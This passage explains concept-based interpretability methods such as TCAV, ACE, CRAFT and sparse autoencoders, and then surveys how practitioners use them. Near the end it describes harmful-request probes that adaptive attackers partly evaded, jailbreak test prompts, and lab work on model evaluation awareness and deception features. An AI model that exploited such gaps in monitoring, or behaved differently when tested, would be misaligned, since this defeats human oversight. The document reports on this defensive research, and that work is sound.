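where f is the network's output. The term do(C = 1) means that the researcher adds the concept to the picture, instead of selecting pictures that already contain it. The difference matters when concepts occur together. If most street photographs with bicycles also contain cars, a bicycle classifier will give higher scores to pictures with cars. To find out whether it uses the cars, we have to edit them out and see whether the score changes.

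Goyal and colleagues, including Been Kim, who led the TCAV paper, trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. They made colour a misleading clue and varied how strongly it correlated with the bar's direction. They could then recolour each bar and measure exactly how the network's output changed.

| Red bars among horizontal ones | Red bars among vertical ones | True effect of colour | TCAV score |
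|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

A TCAV score is a share of pictures, not the size of an effect, so a score of 1.00 doesn't contradict an effect of 0.58. The problem is in the first row, where TCAV gives a fairly high score to a colour that the network ignores. In another example, with 90% red horizontal bars and 10% red vertical ones, the score was 1.0 even though the true effect was zero.

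*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) attributes the difference to TCAV capturing only an association between the concept and the prediction. This is slightly too simple, because the sensitivity correctly describes how a tiny change in the activations would affect the logit. The association enters through the vector, which may point partly towards "horizontal" if most of the red examples are horizontal. Counting tiny sensitivities as full positives could also contribute to the difference.

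Coloured bars are easy to edit but most photographs are hard, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept. Using the better of two versions, they estimated effects of 0.02, 0.44, 0.49 and 0.59 for the bars, close to the true values in the table. But a generative model can learn the same misleading associations as the classifier. For example, it might add a car whenever it adds a bicycle.

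Two checks have been suggested for estimates of how much a concept influences a prediction. Changing the class itself should have a large effect on the output, and changing an irrelevant concept should have almost none. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are wrong, but passing both doesn't prove that they are right. Some effects also have no clear definition, because when two concepts are mutually exclusive, it may be impossible to change one without changing the other.

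With text, people can do the editing. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) began with 2,299 restaurant reviews and grew to 15,089 texts after online workers rewrote the reviews so that only the opinion of the food, service, noise or ambiance changed. When the food went from bad to good, a BERT model's predicted rating rose by an average of 1.90 stars, close to the 1.84-star rise in human ratings.

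They then compared these changes with the predictions of several explanation methods, including a version of TCAV that reports the sensitivity for each rating. None did better overall than a simple baseline, which looks for another real review with the desired opinions and uses the model's output for that review. The comparison puts TCAV at a disadvantage because both methods receive the opinion that is changing, but only the baseline also receives the direction of the change and predicted labels for the opinions in the review. Even so, TCAV's sensitivities aren't a reliable way to predict what a change in a review will do.

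*LIBERTy* (2026), a newer benchmark, avoids human editing by having a language model write texts according to a fully specified causal model. Because the language model always gives the same output for the same input, researchers can change one concept and obtain the text that would have resulted. They can then compare an explanation of a single prediction with the change's effect on the prediction for that text, and a general explanation with the average effect across texts. These comparisons are precise, but they rely on artificial texts.

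### What to report

A TCAV score is hard to interpret without information about how the user obtained it. A sound report contains:

- **The setup.** Name the network, the class, the output and every layer tested, including layers where the result was different. Give the number of class pictures.
- **The vector.** Publish the concept pictures and the comparison pictures, and say how the vector was calculated. Give the classifier's accuracy on new pictures and the vector's similarity to the vectors of related concepts.
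- **The sensitivities.** Show their distribution, or at least their mean and median, next to the TCAV score. Say how many are too close to zero for their sign to be reliable.
- **The significance test.** Give the number of runs, the average score and its spread, as well as the p-value. Compare the concept with shuffled or random sets of pictures, correct for the number of concepts and layers tested, and include a concept that should have no effect.
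- **A larger step.** Move the activations a measurable distance along the vector, give the length of the step, and report how much the output changes.
- **An edited input.** Change the concept in some real inputs and report the effect on the output. If this isn't possible, describe the result as sensitivity to a vector and don't claim that the concept caused the prediction.

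## Finding concepts without choosing them in advance

A test with a concept activation vector covers only the concepts the user thinks to test. Someone who wants to know how a classifier recognises basketball might test "ball" and "hoop". In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) instead used a program to search the activations of Inception-v3 for concepts. The most important one for basketball was the players' jerseys, which appeared in 48 of the 50 training pictures they looked at.

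### Activations as a sum of directions

Most methods of this kind have the same two steps, according to *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. They approximate each input's activations a by combining a few directions from a dictionary, then score each direction for importance:

$$a\approx\sum_{j=1}^{k}u_j v_j$$

The directions v_j are the same for all inputs, and the coefficients u_j show how much of each direction an input contains. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the dictionary contains (2, 0, 1), which represents stripes, and (0, 1, 0), which represents grass. A zebra picture's activations of (4, 2, 2) are then 2 × stripes + 2 × grass. If the zebra logit is the sum of the first and third activations, stripes contribute 2 × (2 + 1) = 6 to it. Grass contributes 0 even though it is needed to describe the activations, so the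 importance step can't be skipped.

The methods place different constraints on the coefficients and directions. K-means clustering replaces each input's activations with the nearest cluster centre, so each input gets exactly one concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows any mixture, including negative amounts, but its directions must be at right angles to each other. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows mixtures but no negative numbers, so it can only build activations by adding parts. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) uses the same form to describe supervised concept bottleneck models, which pass every prediction through a layer of labelled concepts.

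*A Holistic Approach* compared three of these methods on the next-to-last layer of ResNet-50, using ten ImageNet classes. The last column shows how much the directions changed when the researchers extracted them from different subsets of the pictures.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of coefficients that are zero | Change between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
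| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

PCA reconstructs the activations best but is the least stable. NMF is nearly as accurate and much more stable, so it is a reasonable compromise.

Once a layer has been rewritten in terms of concepts, any of the contribution scores described earlier can be applied to the concept coefficients instead of to neurons. In the next-to-last layer, where the logit is a weighted sum, gradient times input and integrated gradients provably rank the concepts in the best possible order for tests that remove or add them one at a time.

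### ACE: clustering pieces of pictures

Ghorbani and colleagues call their method Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE). For each class, it works as follows:

1. Take 50 pictures of the class and cut each one into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full picture, fill the empty space with grey, and record its activations in a late layer.
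3. Group the segments into 25 clusters with k-means and keep the 40 segments closest to each centre.
4. Discard clusters that come from only a few pictures or contain very few segments.
5. Treat each remaining cluster as a set of concept examples and compute its TCAV score.

The clusters made sense to people. About 30 participants looked at sets of six images and tried to pick the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts that people had labelled. They agreed less on what to call each concept, with an average of 56% using the most common word or a synonym.

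To test the concepts' importance, Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five highest-scoring ones from pictures that the network had classified correctly. The network then misclassified more than 80% of them, which is less surprising given that five concepts can cover much of an object. In a more informative test, they pasted segments of a class's top four concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly. Jerseys alone seemed to be enough for it to predict "basketball".

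ACE can also split one concept into several. It found wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similar scores, and it isn't clear whether the network also distinguishes them. Another weakness is that the network may react to the grey filling as well as to the segment.

### CRAFT: adding up parts

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) avoids the filling by using rectangular crops, and uses NMF so that a crop can contain several concepts. It starts with all the pictures that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. It averages each channel over all positions, so grass at the top of a picture counts as the same concept as grass at the bottom. NMF then finds the directions and coefficients.

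To score a concept, CRAFT multiplies the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1 and records how the output varies. The concept's total Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if every other coefficient were fixed. If the output is 3m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random multipliers, the two terms' variances are in the ratio 9 to 1, so the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. Unlike a TCAV score, the index depends on the size of the effect and includes interactions between concepts.

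If a concept is hard to interpret, the user can take the 10% of crops where it is strongest and repeat the factorisation in an earlier layer. This helps because concepts of the same class tend to merge in layers closer to the output. In a test with 73 people, about three quarters of the answers matched a crop to the refined concept instead of the original one.

CRAFT can also draw a separate heatmap for each concept. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", and an ordinary heatmap didn't explain why. CRAFT's two most influential concepts were dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow. Probably no one would have thought to test for ski trousers.

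Fel and colleagues also measured whether explanations help people predict a network's output for new pictures. The table shows accuracy relative to that of people who saw no explanations, so 1 means no benefit.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves, with a biased network | Leaves, which are hard for non-experts to classify | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
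| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped people a lot when the network relied on a misleading clue. Its lead on leaves was small, and on foxes people did worse with it than with no explanation.

### How complete a set of concepts is

Ten concepts can all have high scores and still leave most of a network's behaviour unexplained. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure how much of the network's accuracy the concepts can recover without the rest of the layer:

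$$\eta=\frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts alone}-\text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the network}-\text{chance}}$$

To get the first number, they compute how strongly each part of an input matches each concept, and train a small network to turn these scores back into the layer's activations. The original network then finishes the calculation. If the full network is 90% accurate, the concepts alone give 75% and chance is 2%, the completeness is 0.73/0.88 = 0.83. (This is a different property from the completeness of integrated gradients, which concerns the sum of the scores.)

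Suppose the output depends on whether an odd number of three independent concepts are present, and each concept occurs in half the inputs. Any two concepts predict the output no better than chance, so their completeness is 0, but all three have a completeness of 1. TCAV could miss them, because each concept raises the output as often as it lowers it. Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the completeness between the concepts, which gives each one a third.

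One method searches for concepts that maximise completeness, while also favouring concepts that differ from each other and whose own examples are similar. In artificial pictures where five of 15 shapes determined the labels, people identified all five from this method's examples, compared with an average of 3.9 for PCA, 3.8 for k-means and 3.0 for ACE. For a network that classifies film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Two were negative, with words such as "worst" and "not", and two were mostly positive.

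A set of concepts can score high even if people can't understand them, since a set with as many directions as the layer has neurons could recover nearly everything. Training the small network can also be slow, but *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that it isn't necessary for a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction. For example, if half the pictures have stripes, and the network predicts "zebra" for 90% of those and 10% of the others, knowing only whether a picture has stripes is enough to guess the network's prediction correctly 90% of the time.

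### Sparse autoencoders

ACE and CRAFT find a few concepts for one class. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary for everything a layer does, usually in a language model, and the dictionary can have many more directions than the layer has neurons. It computes the coefficients from the activations and uses them to rebuild the activations:

$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wa+b),\qquad \hat a=\sum_j u_j v_j,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j u_j$$

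Training on a large collection of text adjusts W, b and the directions to reduce the loss. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes most coefficients to zero. Researchers then use another language model to describe each direction, called a feature, as they do for neurons.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are the ones the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

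### Discovered and supervised directions compared

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with supervised methods on two layers each of the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts per layer from descriptions of existing autoencoder features, and gave the supervised methods 144 labelled examples of each. The detection task was to distinguish text that contains a concept from text that doesn't, including hard cases that use a related word in another sense. In the steering task, they changed the model's activations to make it write about the concept while following an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any rating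 of 0 makes the score 0.

The autoencoders were not competitive at either detection or steering. The difference of means, which has the same formula as PatternCAV, was among the best methods for detection and also beat the autoencoders at steering. Prompting the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. The concepts came from the autoencoders' own feature descriptions, so the choice of concepts doesn't explain the poor results, but inaccurate descriptions might.

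In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, which included new jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply) and new harmless disguises, such as asking for a harmful text in capital letters. They had expected a classifier that used only a few features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

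| Classifier's input | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All the layer's activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Couldn't fit even the training prompts | Much worse |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good | Distinctly worse |

Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder was probably losing relevant information, because a classifier trained on its full reconstruction also did worse on new prompts. The model may also have no single feature for harmful intent, but that would not by itself explain this result. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models one of its two main goals, but gave basic research on them a lower priority after these results and similar ones elsewhere.

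The features revealed that harmful and harmless prompts in the training data had different formatting, such as brackets at the end. The team fixed this before the comparison, which may have helped the ordinary classifier. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well. Autoencoders did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard classifiers gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about that research, Subhash and Josh suggest that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

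In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut AxBench. When they used labelled examples to select and describe features, autoencoders steered nearly as well as LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning. The original features were therefore better than their descriptions had suggested. But the main advantage of autoencoders is that they need no labels, and a user who has labelled examples of a concept can compute a difference of means instead.

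### ConEx: heatmaps for named concepts

*ConEx* automates the choice of concepts in a different way. It takes them from a language model's knowledge of each class instead of from the activations, so every concept has a name from the start:

1. GPT-4o lists visual attributes of each class, such as "long sharp beak" for a green heron.
2. A segmentation model looks for each attribute in the pictures. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of a class's pictures and pass a test of how much of the object they cover, which left 3,602 for ImageNet.
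3. For each attribute, a difference of means between 100 segments that show it and 100 that show other attributes gives a concept vector.
4. The vector's average entry for each channel serves as that channel's weight in a map of where the concept appears. ConEx multiplies this map by a layer-wise relevance map, so only places where the concept is present and relevant stay bright.
5. ConEx blanks out the concept's region and measures the relative drop in the class's probability. A drop from 0.8 to 0.6 gives the concept a weight of 0.25. The final heatmap is the weighted sum of the concepts' maps.

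With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, removing pixels in the order of ConEx's heatmap left an average class score of 8.5, compared with 9.5 for the best competing method and 12.7 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). ConEx has an advantage on this test because step 5 already measures the effect of removing parts of the picture. In a user study, 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to the right set of examples 72% of the time for ConEx and 58% for ACE.

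ConEx can't find a concept that GPT-4o doesn't list. A list of a shovel's attributes is unlikely to include ski trousers, for example, and requiring concepts to cover the object makes it harder to find background concepts. For vision transformers, ConEx produces only scores for whole classes, not concept heatmaps.

### Which route to take

A supervised vector is the better choice when the suspected problem is already known, such as a skin-cancer classifier relying on rulers in the photographs. It takes a few dozen examples, and evidence from language models suggests it will detect the concept more reliably than a discovered feature. Discovery is more useful when a network makes mistakes that nobody can explain. *A Holistic Approach* used it to find that a network had labelled an orange "lemon" because of the texture of the peel. The user can then collect pictures with and without the suspected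 cause and test it with a supervised vector or, better, by editing the pictures.

Discovered directions have no names. As Lee and colleagues point out, someone has to inspect ACE's clusters by hand, and automatic descriptions of autoencoder features can be wrong in the ways discussed for neurons.

The directions can also change from one run to the next. NMF has no unique solution, and its usual algorithm finds only a local optimum, so a different starting point can produce different concepts. Autoencoder training also varies between runs, and *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes a more stable version for large vision models. A simple precaution is to repeat the extraction with another random seed and another sample of inputs, match the directions by cosine similarity, and interpret only those that reappear.

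## How far practitioners use these methods, and why

In surveys of people who use explanation methods at work, few say they score neurons or test concepts. Most use feature attributions, and the two tools they name most often, LIME and SHAP, don't use the model's internals. Both run the model on many altered copies of an input, for example with some words removed, and work out from the outputs how much each feature contributed. LIME fits a simple linear model to those outputs, and SHAP estimates Shapley values.

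### What the surveys found

Feature attribution was already the dominant explanation method in 2020. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 30 interviewees described how their organisations used explanations. Six of the eight deployments the paper lists relied on feature attribution. The main users were engineers checking or debugging their own models, and explanations rarely reached the people affected by the predictions.

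None of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed reported deploying a method that explains a model as a whole, though some had studied such methods in research. The researchers count TCAV among these methods. But they deliberately focused on explanations of single predictions, and most of the organisations in the deployment interviews belonged to one non-profit network, the Partnership on AI.

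One company in the study, which detected drivers' facial expressions in video, had a problem that seems suited to concept methods. Its engineers used heatmaps to check which parts of the image the detectors relied on. The detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could check the heatmaps for one video, but they couldn't summarise them across 100 million frames. A TCAV score summarises many pictures, though it might have worked poorly here, since concepts that occur together tend to have similar vectors.

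Two years later, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 14 doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers who study models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All 26 had used methods such as LIME and SHAP, and 12 had also used gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Grad-CAM uses a convolutional layer's activations, so some of the 12 had probably used a form of layer attribution. The study included only people who regularly used explanations, so its results don't show how common explanations are in medicine or policy.

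Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence for text models in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*. They interviewed 15 people between December 2023 and September 2024, about two thirds of them from industry. All 15 used LIME or SHAP, and six also used gradient-based methods. Three mentioned other methods, such as attention scores or decision trees, but nobody mentioned scoring neurons or testing concepts. Eleven said their methods weren't enough for their goals.

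Fifteen interviewees are too few to rule out moderate use of neuron or concept methods. If one practitioner in ten used them, a random sample of 15 would include no users about 21% of the time. The sample also wasn't random, because the researchers contacted 94 people and only 14 expressed interest. The fifteenth interviewee came through a referral.

The newest survey found more use of concepts. In *Position* (July 2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues reported on 34 people who had each described a recent project that used explanations. The researchers also used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences.

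| Type of method | Respondents who used it | Papers mainly about it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 70.6% | 18% |
| Concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders | 29.4% | 31% |
| Mechanistic interpretability (analysis of a model's internal calculations) | 11.8% | 19% |

The two columns measure different things, so the gap between them may not mean that researchers have moved on from feature attribution while users have not. A paper counts only if a method is its main subject, whereas a respondent counts for each method they have used. An established tool can have many users without anyone writing new papers about it. The categories also overlap, because a paper on sparse autoencoders can count as both concept-based and mechanistic. The language model's answers agreed with the researchers' own in 88% of cases, but the researchers checked only 25 cases.

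The share for concept-based methods is about 30% in both columns, so the survey doesn't show that users neglect them. However, 24 of the 34 respondents worked in academia and only six in industry. Even if the sample had been random, 10 out of 34 would be compatible with a true share from about 17% to 46%. The survey also doesn't report how many of the ten had built a concept activation vector rather than using an autoencoder or another concept method.

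Respondents were happier with explanations than the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed. About three quarters said explanations had helped moderately or significantly. Both results can be true, because a method can help and still fall short of what its user needs. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

### Reasons with support in the surveys

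Participants in these studies weren't asked why they don't score neurons or test concepts, so any explanation is partly inference. The best-supported one is that people choose what is easy and familiar. In the 2026 survey, 18 of the 34 respondents picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Only ten mentioned rigorous research behind it.

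LIME and SHAP work with almost any model and take much less preparation than a concept test. Most users also know too little about the methods to compare them on their merits. Of the 26 people interviewed by Lakkaraju and colleagues, 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood those of any other method.

Practitioners also cite poor software as an obstacle. Some of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees complained that nobody maintained the libraries they needed. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* Seven mentioned a lack of standard approaches, and one said explanations often required custom code because no ready-made tool existed.

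In the 2026 survey, only four of the 34 respondents had trouble finding a ready-made implementation. But the question was about a method they had used, so the figure wouldn't include anyone who gave up on a method for lack of software.

Software is a particular problem for language models with many users. *Undercurrent* (2026) explains that the programs that run these models process text from many requests in a single pass, and that the request a given row of activations belongs to changes at every step. A classifier that reads activations correctly in a researcher's notebook therefore can't simply be moved to a public service. The paper offers software to solve this, but anyone who uses it still has to supply their own classifiers.

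Practitioners complain most about checking explanations and conveying them to others. In the 2026 survey, 15 of the 34 respondents didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 15 found the results hard to understand or to explain to end users. Of the 26 doctors and policy researchers, 24 disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was. Ten of the 14 practitioners in the study by Habiba and colleagues had trouble communicating with non-technical people.

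These complaints come mostly from people who use feature attribution, so they help explain why practitioners are dissatisfied but not why they prefer feature attribution to methods based on neurons or concepts. Difficulty conveying results might even favour concepts, since "stripes" is easier to explain to a customer than a heatmap, but none of the surveys tested this.

Neuron scores could still be at a disadvantage because of how people check explanations. The most common check in the 2026 survey was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. A loan officer can do this with a list of columns such as income and age, but not with a list of neurons until someone has worked out what each neuron responds to.

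### Reasons that rest on inference

Many organisations use models that have no hidden layers to examine. Bhatt and colleagues found that many still used older techniques such as logistic regression and support vector machines, and a researcher told them that many financial institutions apply such models to tables. The columns of a table usually have names already, so there is less need to search for concepts. The surveys support the claim that many organisations use these models, but it is an inference that this explains the low use of neuron and concept methods. This explanation also can't account for the results of Dhaini and colleagues, who asked about models for text.

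Limited access to models is also a plausible reason. LIME and SHAP need only inputs and outputs, which companies provide when they sell access to a model over the internet. Layer attribution and concept vectors need activations, and usually gradients too. None of the surveys measured how often lack of access stops people from using these methods. It can't be the whole explanation, because 12 of the 26 people in the 2022 study and six of the 15 in the 2025 study used gradient-based methods, which also require access to the model's internals.

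Collecting examples also takes work, which the user has to repeat for every concept. No interviewee is reported to have given this as a reason. In the 2026 survey, ten of the 34 respondents had problems with "computational resources or data", but the question combined the two.

Finally, few people may want the kind of explanation that TCAV gives. A bank that refuses a loan has to explain that one decision, while a TCAV score describes a whole class. All 26 people in the 2022 study said they looked at explanations of individual predictions. But 21 of them also disliked how little they could learn about groups of cases from current methods, and one asked why all the research focused on single predictions. TCAV had been available for more than four years by then, so part of the problem may be that potential users hadn't heard of it.

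### What experts did with a ready-made tool

If software and effort are the main obstacles, people should be able to use these methods once someone else has done the preparation. An interview study supports this. In *From Attribution to Action* (April 2026), Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a web tool for examining CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Seven of the eight had never tried steering a model through its activations.

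The tool used a sparse autoencoder to split CLIP's representation of a picture into components, and ranked them by activation times gradient. Each component came with a description and example pictures. Participants could then move a slider m between −1 and 1, which changed the component's activation from a to

$$a'=a(1+m)$$

A value of −1 removes the component and a value of 1 doubles it.

In the first task, text written on an object made CLIP give the wrong label. In the second, replacing a man with a woman in a photograph shifted the prediction towards a lower-status job. All eight participants corrected both errors, taking an average of 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second. Seven did so mainly by suppressing components they suspected. Before steering the model, two participants expressed strong trust in the explanations because they seemed plausible. Afterwards, six based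 their trust on how the model had responded to their changes.

The tasks were easy, however. The causes of the errors were visible in the pictures, and the tool showed the correct label, so a participant could succeed by moving sliders until the prediction matched it. One person fixed the first error in four attempts without working out what was wrong. Participants always did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain why the second took fewer attempts. Only one participant understood exactly what the slider did.

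Correcting the model's result for one picture also doesn't repair the model. Three participants pointed this out, and three worried that changing one component could affect others. Labarta and colleagues make the same point and call for tests on whole datasets. Their study therefore shows that newcomers can use such a tool within a 40-minute session, but not that it would help them with a fault they couldn't see for themselves.

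### Uses in medicine

Several of the documented uses are medical. The 14 doctors in the 2022 study used explanations to understand models that diagnose conditions ranging from diabetes to rare cancers. In the retinopathy case, a concept test suggested a reason for a model's grading errors. Labarta and colleagues show a skin-lesion model that misclassified a melanoma after someone added the word "regular" to the picture. Suppressing a single component that responded to text restored the correct diagnosis. None of these research examples shows that a hospital uses concept vectors or neuron scores in routine care.

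### Use inside AI laboratories

AI companies provide stronger evidence of regular use, though mainly for monitoring models. A monitoring probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The simplest kind is linear, like the one behind a concept activation vector. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They report that their findings informed the probes now running in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

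The probes' advantage is their low cost, since Gemini already computes the activations they use and the only extra work is running the probe. The best probes performed about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The team also tested a combination in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. It made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error estimates were imprecise.

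Simple linear probes did poorly on long prompts because they average their scores over all the tokens, which dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. If ten consecutive tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.05. The team's preferred probe averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, here 5. It also passes the activations through a small neural network first, so it no longer corresponds to a single direction. Even the improved probes did little to stop attackers who adapted their prompts to get past them.

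A probe like this only detects a concept, so its success is evidence for building concept vectors but little evidence for or against the sensitivity tests that TCAV adds.

Laboratories also examine activations before releasing a model. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, covers evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Anthropic measured awareness that the model didn't put into words, and inhibited the model's internal representations of that awareness. Inhibiting them changes the activations, whereas a probe only reads them. Anthropic also used probes for emotions to assess the model's welfare.

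According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the card's alignment assessment, Anthropic also used autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and distress to search transcripts from the model's training. An automated system flagged transcripts in which a feature was in the top 1% of its activations, grouped them, and filtered them for worrying behaviour. A relative threshold will flag some transcripts from any model, so a flag is a reason to read the transcript, not evidence of misconduct.

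In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that Anthropic's earlier study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the reasons his team changed direction. The team now judges its methods by whether they help with testable safety problems in current models.

It is harder to tell how far this extends beyond a few companies. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) calls safety monitoring a common production use of probes, but cites only the Gemini paper for this. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) cites another example, a Goodfire report on using autoencoder-based probes to detect personal data at the Japanese company Rakuten. Most of these accounts come from the organisations that built the systems. They cover language models, whereas most of the surveys cover other kinds of model or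 small text classifiers.

### When the methods repay their cost

Probes are most clearly worth building when someone asks the same question about the same model many times, as with the Gemini probes. If collecting examples, training a probe and testing it takes a week, that is far too much work to explain one prediction, but almost no work per prompt if the probe then checks millions of them. The work is harder to justify if the model changes often, because a probe trained on one model's activations generally has to be retrained for the next.

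For debugging, these methods are worth the effort when an error keeps recurring and individual heatmaps don't reveal its cause, as at the driver-monitoring company. They are less worthwhile when the suspected concept is easy to edit in the input, such as a word in a review.

Scoring neurons takes little effort with a library such as Captum. Most of the work is finding out what the top neurons respond to. Neuron-level analysis is rarely worth the effort for a quick check of a single prediction, but it is worthwhile when the same neurons matter for many predictions or when another team has already published descriptions of them.

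When the data is in tables, a simpler model may remove the need for any of these methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed nine people who used only models simple enough to read directly. Seven of them said this had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34 who used separate explanation methods. The group is tiny and its members may have had easier problems, but trying a simple model first takes little effort.

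Researchers haven't settled when a detailed analysis of a large language model's internals is worth doing, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this among the open problems. Meanwhile, users can at least decide beforehand how they would respond to each possible result, for example by collecting new training data, retraining the model or delaying its release. In the 2026 survey, 13 of the 34 respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their existing work.
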